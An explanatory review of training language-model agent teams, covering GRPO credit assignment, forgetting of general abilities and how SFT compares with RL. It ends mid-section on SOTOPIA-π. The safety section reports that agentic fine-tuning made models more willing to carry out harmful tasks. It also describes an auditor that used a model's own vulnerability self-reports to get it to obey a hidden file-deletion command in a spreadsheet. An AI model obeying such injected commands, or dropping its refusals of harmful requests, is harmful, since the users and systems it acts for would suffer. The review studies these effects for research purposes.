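# Multi-agent tuning: training language models to work together without losing general abilities

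## What multi-agent tuning is and how its gains and losses are measured

Multi-agent tuning means training a language model's weights so that it gets better results when it works with other agents. The weights are the billions of numbers inside the model that determine how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. An agent here is a language model that acts over several steps, using tools such as a search engine or exchanging messages with other models. Developers put agents into teams to write software, search the web and solve mathematics problems. The usual reason for training such agents further, given in *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026), is that pre-training never exposes a model to a real exchange between several parties, and better instructions can only partly make up for this.

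In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on small mazes. They gave two copies of a model the same maze, hid about half the squares from each copy, and required both to agree on every move. Nearly all the models did worse in pairs than one copy did with the whole map. In one failed run, both copies of grok-3 wrote positions as pairs of numbers, but one put the row first while the other read the first number as the column.

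A method counts as multi-agent tuning only if it changes a model's weights. In *From Agents to Edges*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) improved a four-agent team by rewriting the instructions at both ends of each communication link and testing the revisions in runs of the whole team. This is prompting, since no weights changed, but prompting is a serious rival to tuning. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) closed a substantial part of the gap between paired and solo work with four additions to the prompt, addressing unsupported claims, unasked questions, failure to combine both agents' information, and answers accepted without checking. A tuned team therefore ought to beat an untuned team that has good instructions, which is a harder test than beating one without them.

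Using a team only to produce training data is also not multi-agent tuning. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites one such method, Chain-of-Agents, which distils trajectories from several agents into a single model. A trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task, with the model's text, tool calls, messages and results. The finished model works alone, so its gains are weak evidence of how it would behave with a partner.

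### Team forms

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, sorts teams into six overlapping forms, but four simpler types are enough to follow most training experiments. In the first, an orchestrator splits a job among subagents and combines what they return. To compare prices at forty hospitals, for example, it would start a subagent for each hospital or group of hospitals. In a planner and tool-user pair, one agent decides what to look up next, while the other writes the search queries, reads the results and sends back a summary. In a discussion, several agents answer the same question, then read one another's answers and revise their own until a vote or a judge decides the final answer. Agents can also work as equals, each holding part of the information, as in the maze experiment.

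The members of a team may share one set of weights, with different instructions for each role, or each may have its own weights. Feng and colleagues trained teams both ways, using a two-agent loop for mathematics and a three-agent hierarchy for search. In many projects, developers train only the orchestrator and keep the subagents frozen.

### How the weights change

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce fixed example outputs. A developer collects prompts with good responses, such as messages from successful team runs. For each token of a response, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model gives that token. SFT minimises the average of −log π(y | x), where x is the prompt, y is the example response and π(y | x) is the model's probability of producing y given x.

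Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts. The model produces an answer, a program or a judge scores it with a reward, and the update makes rewarded behaviour more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares the objectives of SFT and RL. RL minimises the average of −A(x, y) log π(y | x). Here the responses y come from the current version of the model being trained, which makes the data "on-policy". The weight A, called the advantage, is positive for a response that did better than its comparison group and negative for one that did worse. RL can therefore lower the probability of bad answers, which SFT has no mechanism to do.

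Most of the multi-agent work uses an RL method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model attempts the same problem several times, and GRPO scores each attempt against the others:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one of four attempts is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If two attempts are correct, each correct attempt gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes no reward signal.

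The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the division gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all the attempts agree. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question. By the formula, a lone correct answer among 64 would receive an advantage of about 7.9, while a correct answer in a group with 32 successes would receive 1. Some researchers propose dropping the division, but the model would then learn less from rare successes on hard problems. For a team, each attempt is a full run by all the agents, so the computation needed grows quickly with group size.

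KL divergence measures how far a trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of another model, usually the one it started as. It is the sum, over all possible outputs, of each starting probability times the natural logarithm of its ratio to the new probability. If the starting model gives two possible next words a probability of one half each, and training shifts them to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.02. If training shifts them to 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.51. Swapping the two models in the formula changes 0.51 to 0.37, so a reported KL value means little without its direction.

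During training, developers can add KL to the objective as a penalty to keep the model near its starting point. *DeepSeekMath* did so with a coefficient of 0.04. After training, researchers use KL to measure how much the model's behaviour has changed.

### Credit in a team

A reward at the end of a task doesn't show which actions earned it. Working that out is called credit assignment, and it is hard even with one agent. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a software-repair setup in which an agent took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Plain GRPO gives every one of those tokens the same advantage, so if a wrong tool call on turn three ruins the attempt, dozens of sensible later actions get the same penalty.

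A team makes this worse. The simplest training signal is a team reward, which every member receives equally for the group's result. An agent that did almost nothing in a successful run therefore gets as much credit as the one that solved the problem. A single message from a critic ("this plan will not work, because…") can rescue a very long run but gets no more credit than routine messages.

To find out how a run would have gone without a particular message, a trainer has to go back to the point where it was sent and run the team again with the message changed. The rest of the original record can't be reused, because the other agents would have read something different and acted differently. This takes many extra runs and requires restoring the state of every tool and website involved. The same problem affects an orchestrator's choice to start a subagent. If the run succeeds, the log doesn't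 show what would have happened had the orchestrator done the job itself. Methods for handling these problems are still scarce. Zhang's survey of credit assignment covers 56 core methods, of which only four are for multi-agent systems.

Part of the difficulty comes from the arithmetic of GRPO, and this part can be fixed. For example, a team might have a solver that acts in all four attempts at a problem and a repairer that acts only in the two attempts where the solver's draft looks wrong. Three attempts succeed, including one that needed repair. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, the group mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the repairer gets an advantage of +0.58 for its success and −1.73 for its failure. On average, training discourages the repairer's behaviour even though it saved one of two bad drafts, because GRPO compares its results with a mean that includes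 the easy attempts in which it did not act.

Feng and colleagues replace the group's mean and standard deviation with figures from only those steps at which the agent in question acted. The repairer's own mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation 0.5, so its advantages become +1 and −1. Their derivation also shows why the mismatch makes training unstable. The main term in the average squared size of an agent's gradient (the signal that sets its weight changes) grows by the factor

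(agent's variance + (agent's mean − group mean)²) / group variance

which for the repairer is (0.25 + 0.0625) / 0.1875, or about 1.67. With their correction the factor is 1. In their experiments this raised average accuracy over plain GRPO by 5.6% on mathematics and 15.2% on multi-turn search, and it removed most of the sudden spikes in gradient size. It does not identify who deserved the reward, though. An idle agent in a winning run still gets a positive advantage.

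### Why other abilities can suffer

General abilities are those the model had before the training and did not practise during it, such as following instructions, recalling knowledge and behaving safely. Forgetting is a decline in these abilities caused by further training. It can happen because many of the weights that shape a message to a teammate also help the model recall a fact about chemistry or decline a dangerous request. An update based only on the team's task can weaken these other abilities, because nothing in its calculation reflects them unless the developer adds a penalty or mixes in other data.

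Shenfeld and colleagues studied a very small example of this. They trained a simple network to sort handwritten digits into odd and even and to recognise items of clothing, then continued training it on the digits alone. The network got worse at recognising clothing, by an amount that depended on how it solved the digit task. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different solutions were equally accurate. Solutions closer in KL to the starting network caused less forgetting. A curve based on KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network (an R² of 0.96) and 71% in the group's experiments with language models.

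That suggests KL could serve as a practical warning sign, since measuring it needs only data from the new task. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, and it describes the relationship as not fully understood. A straight-line fit with that correlation would explain about 27% of the variation. Both studies trained single models, so neither tested a team whose roles all share one set of weights, where training the planner also changes the tool user and the critic.

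Researchers mostly look for such losses with two tests, MMLU and IFEval. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge across 57 subjects, with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Both are easy to run, and their scores are hard to dispute. However, MMLU only requires a model to choose an option, and IFEval does not check whether an answer that follows the instructions is true or useful. Neither tests whether a model refuses harmful requests or keeps to an agreement made ten messages earlier, although keeping agreements matters a good deal in a team.

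A model can pass both tests and still have deteriorated. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model after further training on legal data. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU, rose by 0.4% and its IFEval score by 0.7%, but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. *DeepSeekMath* reports a starker case from an earlier stage of training, in which a 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained first on code and then on mathematics. During the mathematics stage, its MMLU score rose from 25.0% to 36.2%, but its score on the programming test HumanEval fell from 25.0% to 12.2%.

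### Four measurements

A full evaluation of multi-agent tuning needs to measure four things before and after training: the team's score, the same model's score when it works alone, its score with unfamiliar partners or tasks, and its general abilities.

Every project reports the team's score, but that score is ambiguous by itself. A team that starts more subagents makes more attempts, and more attempts tend to find more right answers whether or not the subagents cooperate. In a survey of team training, Zhang criticizes most current benchmarks for recording success but not how much of the work was useful, how much of the communication was redundant, or how many tokens went into coordination.

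For a fair comparison with the team, the single agent should have all the information and tools that the team members have between them, and a comparable budget. In the maze study, Davidson and colleagues first gave one agent the complete map and then gave it the two half-hidden maps together. About a third of the models did significantly worse with the two maps. Without that control, the whole drop from the complete-map score to the pair's score would have looked like a failure to collaborate. Davidson and colleagues also let the solo agent review its proposed answer. Sun and colleagues did the same because exchanging messages gives a pair several chances to catch a mistake. They call the solo score minus the pair's score the "collaboration tax". Across 32 tasks that one agent could manage alone, the weakest of their 11 models lost roughly half of its solo success when paired. None of these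 models had undergone multi-agent tuning for the study. Measuring the tax before and after such tuning shows whether it fell.

The test should include unfamiliar partners because agents that train together can develop habits that work only between themselves, such as an abbreviation or a fixed order of speaking. *Large Language Models over Networks* identifies working with unfamiliar partners as the more pressing opportunity, since agents on a network often belong to different owners and will meet partners they never trained with. The test should also vary which model speaks first, because Davidson and colleagues found that results for mixed pairs depended heavily on this. It should include new tasks and team sizes too, since an orchestrator that learned with five subagents may do badly with fifty.

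Tests of general abilities compare the trained model with the exact model that entered training, under the same prompts and settings. Studies of single agents provide examples of reasonable tests. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) tested its models on a revised MMLU, IFEval, three sets of mathematics and science problems and a coding test. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a single model for tool use lowered its MMLU score with every training set compared. Given *CapTrack*'s findings, a team model also needs tests of refusal and of consistency over many turns. If the team members have separate weights, each trained member needs its own tests.

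The following numbers are invented, but a project that published only the first row would have an attractive result.

| Measurement | Before tuning | After tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Same model alone | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| With unfamiliar partners | not measured | not measured | unknown |
| IFEval | 82 | 76 | −6 |

The team improved by 12 points, but the model working alone improved by 10. The team had no advantage over the single model before training and led it by two points afterwards. So about two of the 12 points, a sixth of the gain, can count as better collaboration, and most of the gain came from the model learning how to do the task.

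Even the two-point gap may not reflect cooperation. If each score came from 500 problems, the scores of 52 and 50 would each have a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If the team also used more tokens than the single model, the extra attempts alone might explain the gap.

The solo gain may itself come from training with partners, since a model may learn to reason better when partners criticise it. Multi-agent tuning would then be a useful way to train a model that works alone. To test this, the project would have to train a second copy without partners, on the same problems and with the same amount of computing. If that copy also reached 50, the partners contributed nothing to the solo gain.

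The fall on IFEval cannot be subtracted from the 12-point gain, because the two tests measure different things. But failures rose by a third, from 18 to 24 in 100, and they would affect every user who gives the model an ordinary instruction. So for most purposes, the sensible comparison would be between the original model and the tuned model working alone, which gets 50 of the 52 points without the cost of running a team.

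## What agent training does to knowledge and instruction following

The experiments in this section trained single agents, so we can only infer what their results mean for teams. Team members are trained with the same two methods, SFT and RL, and often on the same kind of record of tool calls and results. But none of these experiments trained a model to work with teammates or had several roles share one set of weights.

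### Mixing agent data with ordinary conversation

In 2023, openly available models performed poorly as agents. Meta's Llama 2 models scored near zero on most tests of shopping, web navigation or database work, often because they repeated an action or tried one that did not exist. In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to make such models better agents without damaging their existing abilities.

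They had GPT-4 attempt tasks in six environments, among them an online shop, a simulated household and a database. They kept the attempts that earned full marks, or at least two-thirds in one hard web-navigation task. A pool of 35,341 task instructions yielded 1,866 usable trajectories, each with a short written rationale before every action. Zeng and colleagues then mixed these with a general dataset of about 61,000 conversations between people and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary SFT losses on the two datasets:

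J(θ) = −η · E_agent[log π_θ(y | x)] − (1 − η) · E_general[log π_θ(y | x)]

Here θ is the model's weights, E_agent is an average over the agent trajectories, and E_general is an average over the conversations. The mixing ratio η lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an update would lower the agent loss by 0.4 but raise the conversation loss by 0.15. With η = 1, the total loss falls by 0.4, so training favours the update. With η = 0.2, the total rises by 0.04 (−0.08 + 0.12), so training moves away from it. Including the conversations therefore discourages updates that damage the model's other abilities, but only if those abilities appear in the conversations.

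Zeng and colleagues tried values of η from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on the 7-billion-parameter model. They chose 0.2 because it gave the best results on agent tasks kept out of training, not because it best protected general abilities.

They also trained versions on each dataset alone. The scores below are scaled so that the compared models average 1. The general tests are MMLU, HumanEval, the school mathematics test GSM8K, and MT-Bench, in which a strong model grades conversations.

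| Llama 2 size | Training data | Trained agent tasks | New agent tasks | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | none added | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 7B | agent only | 1.34 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 7B | conversation only | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 7B | mixed | 1.96 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 70B | none added | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 70B | agent only | 2.47 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 70B | conversation only | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
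| 70B | mixed | 2.55 | 1.40 | 0.96 |

Training on agent data alone reduced the 7B model's general score by about two-thirds and made it worse at unfamiliar agent tasks than it had been before. The 70B model's general score fell by only about an eighth. Mixing in general data prevented nearly all of these losses, and the models trained on the mixture did better on the agent tasks they had practised than those trained on agent data alone.

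Training on conversations alone produced almost all of the 7B model's improvement on new agent tasks (0.64 of 0.67), and at 13B it did slightly better than training on the mixture. Adding agent trajectories clearly helped on new tasks only at 70B. Comparing only the original and mixed 7B models would therefore have credited the agent data with a gain that came almost entirely from ordinary conversations.

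The average over general tests also hides some losses. The mixed 13B model fell from 37.5 to 32.4 on GSM8K and from 18.4 to 14.8 on HumanEval. The mixed 70B model gained five points on GSM8K but fell from 62.1 to 59.5 on MMLU. So the claim that *AgentTuning* preserves general abilities holds roughly for the average at two of the three sizes, and less well for particular skills. Unlike IFEval, none of the four tests checks whether a model follows precise instructions.

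### Separating format from reasoning

*Agent-FLAN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the damage from training on agent data alone to the data's format. Most agent datasets of the time used a template called ReAct. Before each action, the model writes a labelled thought, then the label "Action" with the name of a tool, then the tool's inputs in JSON, a rigid notation of brackets and quotation marks. Little of the text that a model has seen before looks like this, so the model has to learn the template and the reasoning inside it at the same time.

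The template is much easier to learn than the content. When Chen and colleagues tracked the two separately on Llama 2, the loss on format tokens dropped quickly to about 0.04, while the loss on content stayed around 0.54. These losses correspond to typical token probabilities of about 96% and 58%. The model soon reproduces the template's brackets almost perfectly but learns much less about which tool to call and why. Chen and colleagues suspected that overfitting to the template also weakens instruction following, because the model starts to use the template where nobody asked for it.

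They built a test for that problem, Agent-H, from 1,845 examples. Some questions call for a tool and others for a plain answer, and the test measures how often the model uses tool-calling language when it should simply reply. The original Llama 2 7B scored 78.7, where higher is better. FireAct, an earlier model of the same size that other researchers had fine-tuned on agent trajectories, scored 40.4. It had also become worse at using tools in general, scoring 9.3 on the tool-use test T-Eval, compared with 27.4 for the original. A model trained in the *AgentTuning* style reached about 84 on Agent-H, so the mixed conversations had already helped.

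Chen and colleagues made three changes to the data:

- They rewrote most trajectories as ordinary dialogue, with short prompts asking for each piece of a tool call in turn. The loss covers only the model's replies, so those prompts add no template for it to memorise. About 10% of the agent data kept the ReAct format, and 2,000 further examples taught the model to produce a format on request.
- They sorted the data by skill and gave less weight to what the model learned fastest. Reasoning, choosing a tool and filling in its inputs received weights of 1, 0.25 and 0.75.
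- They added negative examples, in which a user asks for something that needs a tool when none is available, or asks an ordinary question while irrelevant tools are on offer. In both cases the right response is plain text.

The rewriting raised T-Eval from 61.8 to 64.9, but it also nearly doubled the number of training tokens, from 19.2 to 37.3 million, so the gain could have come from better data or from more data. The reweighted version scored 66.3 with only 18.1 million tokens, which shows that the improvement didn't require more data. Adding negative examples then cut the rate at which the model wrongly used the ReAct template from 15.6% to 9.9%, but lowered T-Eval by 0.3 points.

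Chen and colleagues report that agent data slightly improved general abilities too. On MMLU, models trained on the full mixture scored 0.3 points lower than models trained only on general data at 7B, 1.1 points higher at 13B and 0.5 points higher at 70B. Differences on GSM8K and HumanEval were similarly small. Adding this agent data to a fine-tuning mixture therefore did little harm, but the comparison does not measure forgetting. It leaves out the model before fine-tuning, so it would not reveal a loss that both versions shared.

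This lesson applies fairly directly to teams of agents, though none of the work discussed here tested it. Messages between agents often follow strict templates, and an orchestrator may have to write its plans in JSON. Training a model only on those messages risks the same confusion about when to use the template, especially if the model also has to talk to people.

### Before-and-after tests on newer models

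Newer experiments compare trained models with their starting points more directly. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* tests SFT on four tool-use datasets, with 7,000 examples from each in the main experiments. The starting model was Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba without the usual instruction training. Most of the datasets raised scores on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, which has science questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. All four lowered scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, in addition to the drops on MMLU mentioned earlier. The dataset with the most varied tools and the longest chains of dependent tool calls produced the best score on every test, so it also caused the smallest loss of knowledge.

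The researchers suggest that learning to use tools strengthens logical reasoning. That may be right, but a base model has had little practice at working through a question and stating an answer, and almost any good fine-tuning could teach it to do so. Comparison with a version trained on ordinary conversations, like the one in *AgentTuning*, would show how much of the reasoning gain came from learning to use tools. The losses on knowledge are harder to dismiss because they appeared with all four datasets.

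RL on a customer-service task affected knowledge and instruction following much less. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on 500 retail tasks. The agent handles returns and exchanges for a simulated customer, and it succeeds only if the shop's database ends in the right state. Success rose from 27.2% to 33.2% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 33.6% to 47.9% for a 30-billion-parameter model. When a retail-trained model was tested before and after training, its MMLU score changed by 0.01 points, and its IFEval score rose or fell depending on how strict the scoring was.

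A very different kind of RL did cause losses in two of the three models that Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained to predict their own behaviour in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. In a typical question, the model sees a prompt and an edited version of it, and predicts whether the edit would change its answer. Most of this work involves a single question and answer, so it is not agent training in the usual sense, but it is still a useful test of how RL affects general knowledge because the reward concerned only self-prediction. On MMLU-Pro after training, one model gained 2.6 points and the other two lost about five.

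| Starting model | RL task | Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 instruct model | Retail service | MMLU | 59.60 | 59.61 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3 instruct model | Retail service | MMLU-Pro | 34.38 | 34.25 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3 instruct model | Retail service | IFEval, whole prompt, strict | 82.62 | 82.19 | −0.43 |
| Qwen3 instruct model | Retail service | IFEval, whole prompt, loose | 85.40 | 86.70 | +1.30 |
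| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-prediction | MMLU-Pro | 44.3 | 46.9 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-prediction | MMLU-Pro | 74.3 | 69.7 | −4.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Self-prediction | MMLU-Pro | 73.6 | 68.5 | −5.1 |

The changes within each row are informative, but scores are hard to compare between rows. Before training, the Qwen3 models in the two studies scored 34 and 74 on MMLU-Pro, a gap probably due as much to differences in how the test was run as to differences between the models.

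Zeng, Assis and Wang reasonably call the drops modest and say that none amounts to catastrophic forgetting, a collapse of earlier abilities. But errors rose from 25.7 to 30.3 per hundred questions for Qwen3-8B and from 26.4 to 31.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. That is an increase of nearly a fifth in each case, which is large enough to matter to a developer who wants a better team member.

The amount of training may explain part of the contrast. The retail model trained on 500 tasks once, in batches of 16, for about 31 updates. By default, the self-prediction models trained for 200 updates of 64 prompts each, or 12,800 prompts in all. The type of model may also matter. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B can write out long reasoning before they answer, and training on short structured predictions might have shortened or disrupted that reasoning without erasing any facts. Comparing the length of the models' MMLU-Pro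 answers before and after training would help test this.

### Why RL may forget less than SFT

Despite those losses, RL usually does less damage than SFT in direct comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues used both methods, with many settings, to train dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. As the new skill improved, scores on six unrelated tests, including MMLU and IFEval, stayed nearly flat with RL but fell with SFT. On tool use, the task closest to agent work, the SFT models kept some of their older abilities while their gains were small, then lost them quickly as they approached high accuracy.

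*Retaining by Doing* reports the same pattern on other tasks. The researchers trained each model on one of three skills: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They then measured the average loss of accuracy across the other two skills, a mathematics test and two safety tests. For SFT they used correct answers from a larger Llama model, and for RL they used GRPO. A negative loss in the table means a small improvement.

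| Model | Trained skill | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

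SFT sometimes taught the target skill better, as both IFEval rows show, but it always did more damage to other abilities. A lower learning rate, which makes each weight update smaller, reduced the forgetting but kept SFT from reaching the same target score, even with five times as many passes through the data. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports a milder version of this finding for models trained on mathematics. RL left a more balanced set of skills outside mathematics, while SFT produced uneven gains and losses.

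Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moves the model from its starting point, measured as KL divergence on the new task. A task usually has many acceptable solutions, as in the group's digit experiment. Because RL is on-policy, it can only strengthen answers the model already gives with some probability, so it tends to reach a solution near the starting model. SFT pulls the model towards the teacher's answers, which may be far away. If greater distance goes along with more damage to older abilities, RL should cause less forgetting.

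Suppose a model gives one correct answer, A, 40% of the time, another correct answer, B, 10% of the time, and wrong answers the other half. Discarding the wrong answers and keeping the proportions of the rest gives 80% A and 20% B. Of all the ways to be always right, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, ln 2 or about 0.69, calculated by summing each new probability times the logarithm of its ratio to the old one. Training the model to copy a teacher that always answers B would produce an equally accurate model with a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.30.

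Shenfeld and colleagues prove the general version, that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the perfect solution nearest to the starting model. The proof assumes a finite set of answers, some technical conditions and a convex family of possible models, meaning that a blend of any two members also belongs to the family. Neural networks do not generally meet the convexity condition. In the proof, the nearest solution is the one with the smallest KL in the direction used in the example. The opposite direction predicted forgetting slightly better in the group's digit experiment, though the proof's direction did almost as well, with an R² of 0.93.

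The second part, that a small KL protects other abilities, has been observed but not proven. Shenfeld and colleagues tested it in several ways. In the digit experiment, they computed the perfect labelling nearest to the starting network, and SFT on it caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model caused about as little forgetting as RL. On the chemistry task, they compared four training methods, two using the model's own fresh outputs and two using fixed data. One method of each type also learned from wrong answers. Only the source of the data made a clear difference.

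*Retaining by Doing* also finds that on-policy data is what matters, and rules out some other explanations. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO changed little, except when the researchers trained Llama models on IFEval. REINFORCE, an older and simpler RL method, forgot about as little as GRPO, although it often learned less. The researchers also tested a compromise that takes little compute. The model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, and they ran SFT on the correct ones. This matched ordinary SFT on the target skill with little or no forgetting.

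The KL explanation does not easily account for one result. The researchers also tried SFT on correct answers that the starting model had generated once, before training. By the argument above, those answers should be close to ideal, since filtering the model's own answers gives the nearest perfect solution. Yet the model trained on them forgot severely, probably because repeated training on a fixed sample pushes the model past the distribution the sample came from. It therefore seems to matter when the answers were generated, as well as which model wrote them. Fresh samples would show when the model has started to drift, which a fixed set cannot do.

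The explanation also depends on the model's starting state. *Retaining by Doing* uses a simplified simulation in which bell curves represent the model's knowledge. When the model had only one curve to cover both old and new tasks, the equivalent of SFT caused slightly less forgetting than the equivalent of RL. When it had a separate curve for each, RL kept the old one largely intact, while SFT lost part of it. The researchers think real language models resemble the second case, which seems plausible, but the simulation doesn't establish it.

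### What the argument does not guarantee

The five-point losses on self-prediction show that RL does not always preserve general abilities. Zeng, Assis and Wang used on-policy RL without a KL penalty, as Shenfeld and colleagues did. They also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They expected this to preserve most of the model's behaviour, but two of the three models still lost knowledge.

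The losses have two possible explanations. The models may have moved far from their starting points in KL, which would mean on-policy training did not keep the distance small. Or they may have stayed close on the self-prediction questions while their answers to knowledge questions changed, which would mean a small KL on the new task was not enough to protect knowledge. Measuring the trained models' KL on both sets of questions would show which happened. Either way, developers can't assume that a model trained with RL has kept its knowledge.

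One problem is that the theorem concerns the nearest solution, which can still be far away. If a task requires behaviour that the model rarely shows, every good policy is some distance from the model. Self-prediction may be such a task, because the models had limited skill at it initially. Some questions also had graded rewards, with a bonus for correct formatting, so they do not fit the right-or-wrong case in the proof. And a small adapter does not necessarily mean a small change in behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of the weight changes, with R² values between 0.34 and 0.58, predicted forgetting much less well than KL did.

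RL also does not restore what an earlier stage has lost. Many developers begin with SFT, so that the model can use the tools at all, and then switch to RL. When Zeng, Assis and Wang did this with their self-prediction data, SFT ruined the model's performance on question formats it had not practised, and RL did not recover it. This result concerns transfer between types of self-prediction, not general knowledge, but it is a reason to test the model before SFT as well as before RL.

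Training on fresh data from the model itself can also fail. Liu and colleagues trained a model on its own attempts while a copy of the model, given a successful solution, graded every token. Success on the retail task fell from 27.2% to 22.5%, below the untrained model. The copy had rewarded steps that resembled the solution even when they made no sense at that point in the conversation.

For teams, the main question is whose outputs the model learns from. An agent trained by RL on its own messages is on-policy, even though its partners' messages appear in the prompt, while an agent trained by SFT on a stronger team's logs is off-policy. *Retaining by Doing* lists experience from other agents, along with text from the internet, as less safe to learn from than the model's own data. By that reasoning, copying a good team's transcripts is the riskier way to train an agent for teamwork. Neither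 *Retaining by Doing* nor Shenfeld and colleagues tested a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so the size of RL's advantage in larger models is less certain.

### Refusing harmful requests

Agent training may weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests, because the data consists mostly of completed tasks. *AgentTuning*'s filter kept successful attempts, and a refusal earns no reward in a shopping or database task. *AgentTuning* also counts refusal to answer among the basic mistakes that its training reduced. That was reasonable in its example, where the original Llama 2 declined to correct a tool call and told the user to write the function instead. But a model that sees thousands of requests carried out, and hardly any turned down, may learn to carry out dangerous requests too.

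Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned safety-trained models to do web navigation and code generation. The models became more likely to carry out harmful tasks and less likely to refuse them, although the fine-tuning was not meant to make them less safe.

Their remedy, called PING, adds a short piece of text to the start of each of the agent's responses, which steers the model towards refusing harmful requests. The method finds this prefix by alternating between generating candidates and keeping those that do best on both refusals and ordinary tasks. PING outperformed existing prompting methods, improving refusals without greatly reducing performance on useful work. However, it doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who runs the model without the prefix gets the less careful version. In a team, every member that can act would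 need its own protection.

Developers can also put refusals into the training data. The strongest dataset in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* includes conversations in which a user requests something the service's rules forbid, sometimes with a pretext to get round them. The correct response is to refuse or find a permitted alternative. Training only on these conversations gave worse tool use than training only on permitted requests, while combining the two gave the best results. This teaches the model to enforce a shop's or an airline's policy. The study's general tests covered only knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show whether it also protects against requests for malware. *Agent-FLAN*'s negative examples are even less relevant to safety, since they teach the model to decline when it lacks a tool, not when the request is harmful.

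The comparisons between SFT and RL leave the effect on safety mostly open. *Retaining by Doing* included two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, because earlier work had found that fine-tuning often erodes safe behaviour. But its main results average the safety scores with those for knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. GRPO's average loss was encouragingly close to zero in most cases, although a gain in mathematics could offset a drop in refusals.

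Some evidence suggests that RL on a harmless task can make a model less safe. Zeng, Assis and Wang had an auditor model try to provoke bad behaviour from their trained models, while a judge rated how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 10. In some runs, the auditor first read the target model's own answers about where it might be vulnerable. Self-prediction training raised GPT-OSS-20B's average rating even when the auditor hadn't read those answers.

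In one case, the auditor asked the model to process a spreadsheet that contained a hidden command to delete files. The original GPT-OSS-20B scored 1 with or without the self-reports. A version trained to propose edits that would change its own answers scored 2 without them and 9 with them. This is a single chosen example, and the training had nothing to do with teams. But the auditor's advantage came from knowing the target's weak points, and agents that work together for a long time may reveal a lot about their own weak points to each other.

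## Training on social conversations: SOTOPIA-π

In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on conversations between two agents, then tested how the training affected its knowledge and safety. The study is small and its models are old, but it is an early test of both how well models learn to work together and whether they keep their general abilities. It also revealed a problem with using one model to grade another that later projects have not solved.

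### Two characters with private goals

The test tasks and the scoring come from SOTOPIA, a role-playing environment that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to measure social skills. Each task has a scenario and two characters, each with a private goal. In one task, a seller is asking $100 for an antique chair and aims to get $90, while the buyer aims to pay $80. How much each model knows about the other character depends on the characters' relationship. Friends see each other's whole profile except for secrets, while strangers see nothing. The models take turns to speak, gesture, act or stay silent, and the episode ends after 20 turns or when one of them leaves.

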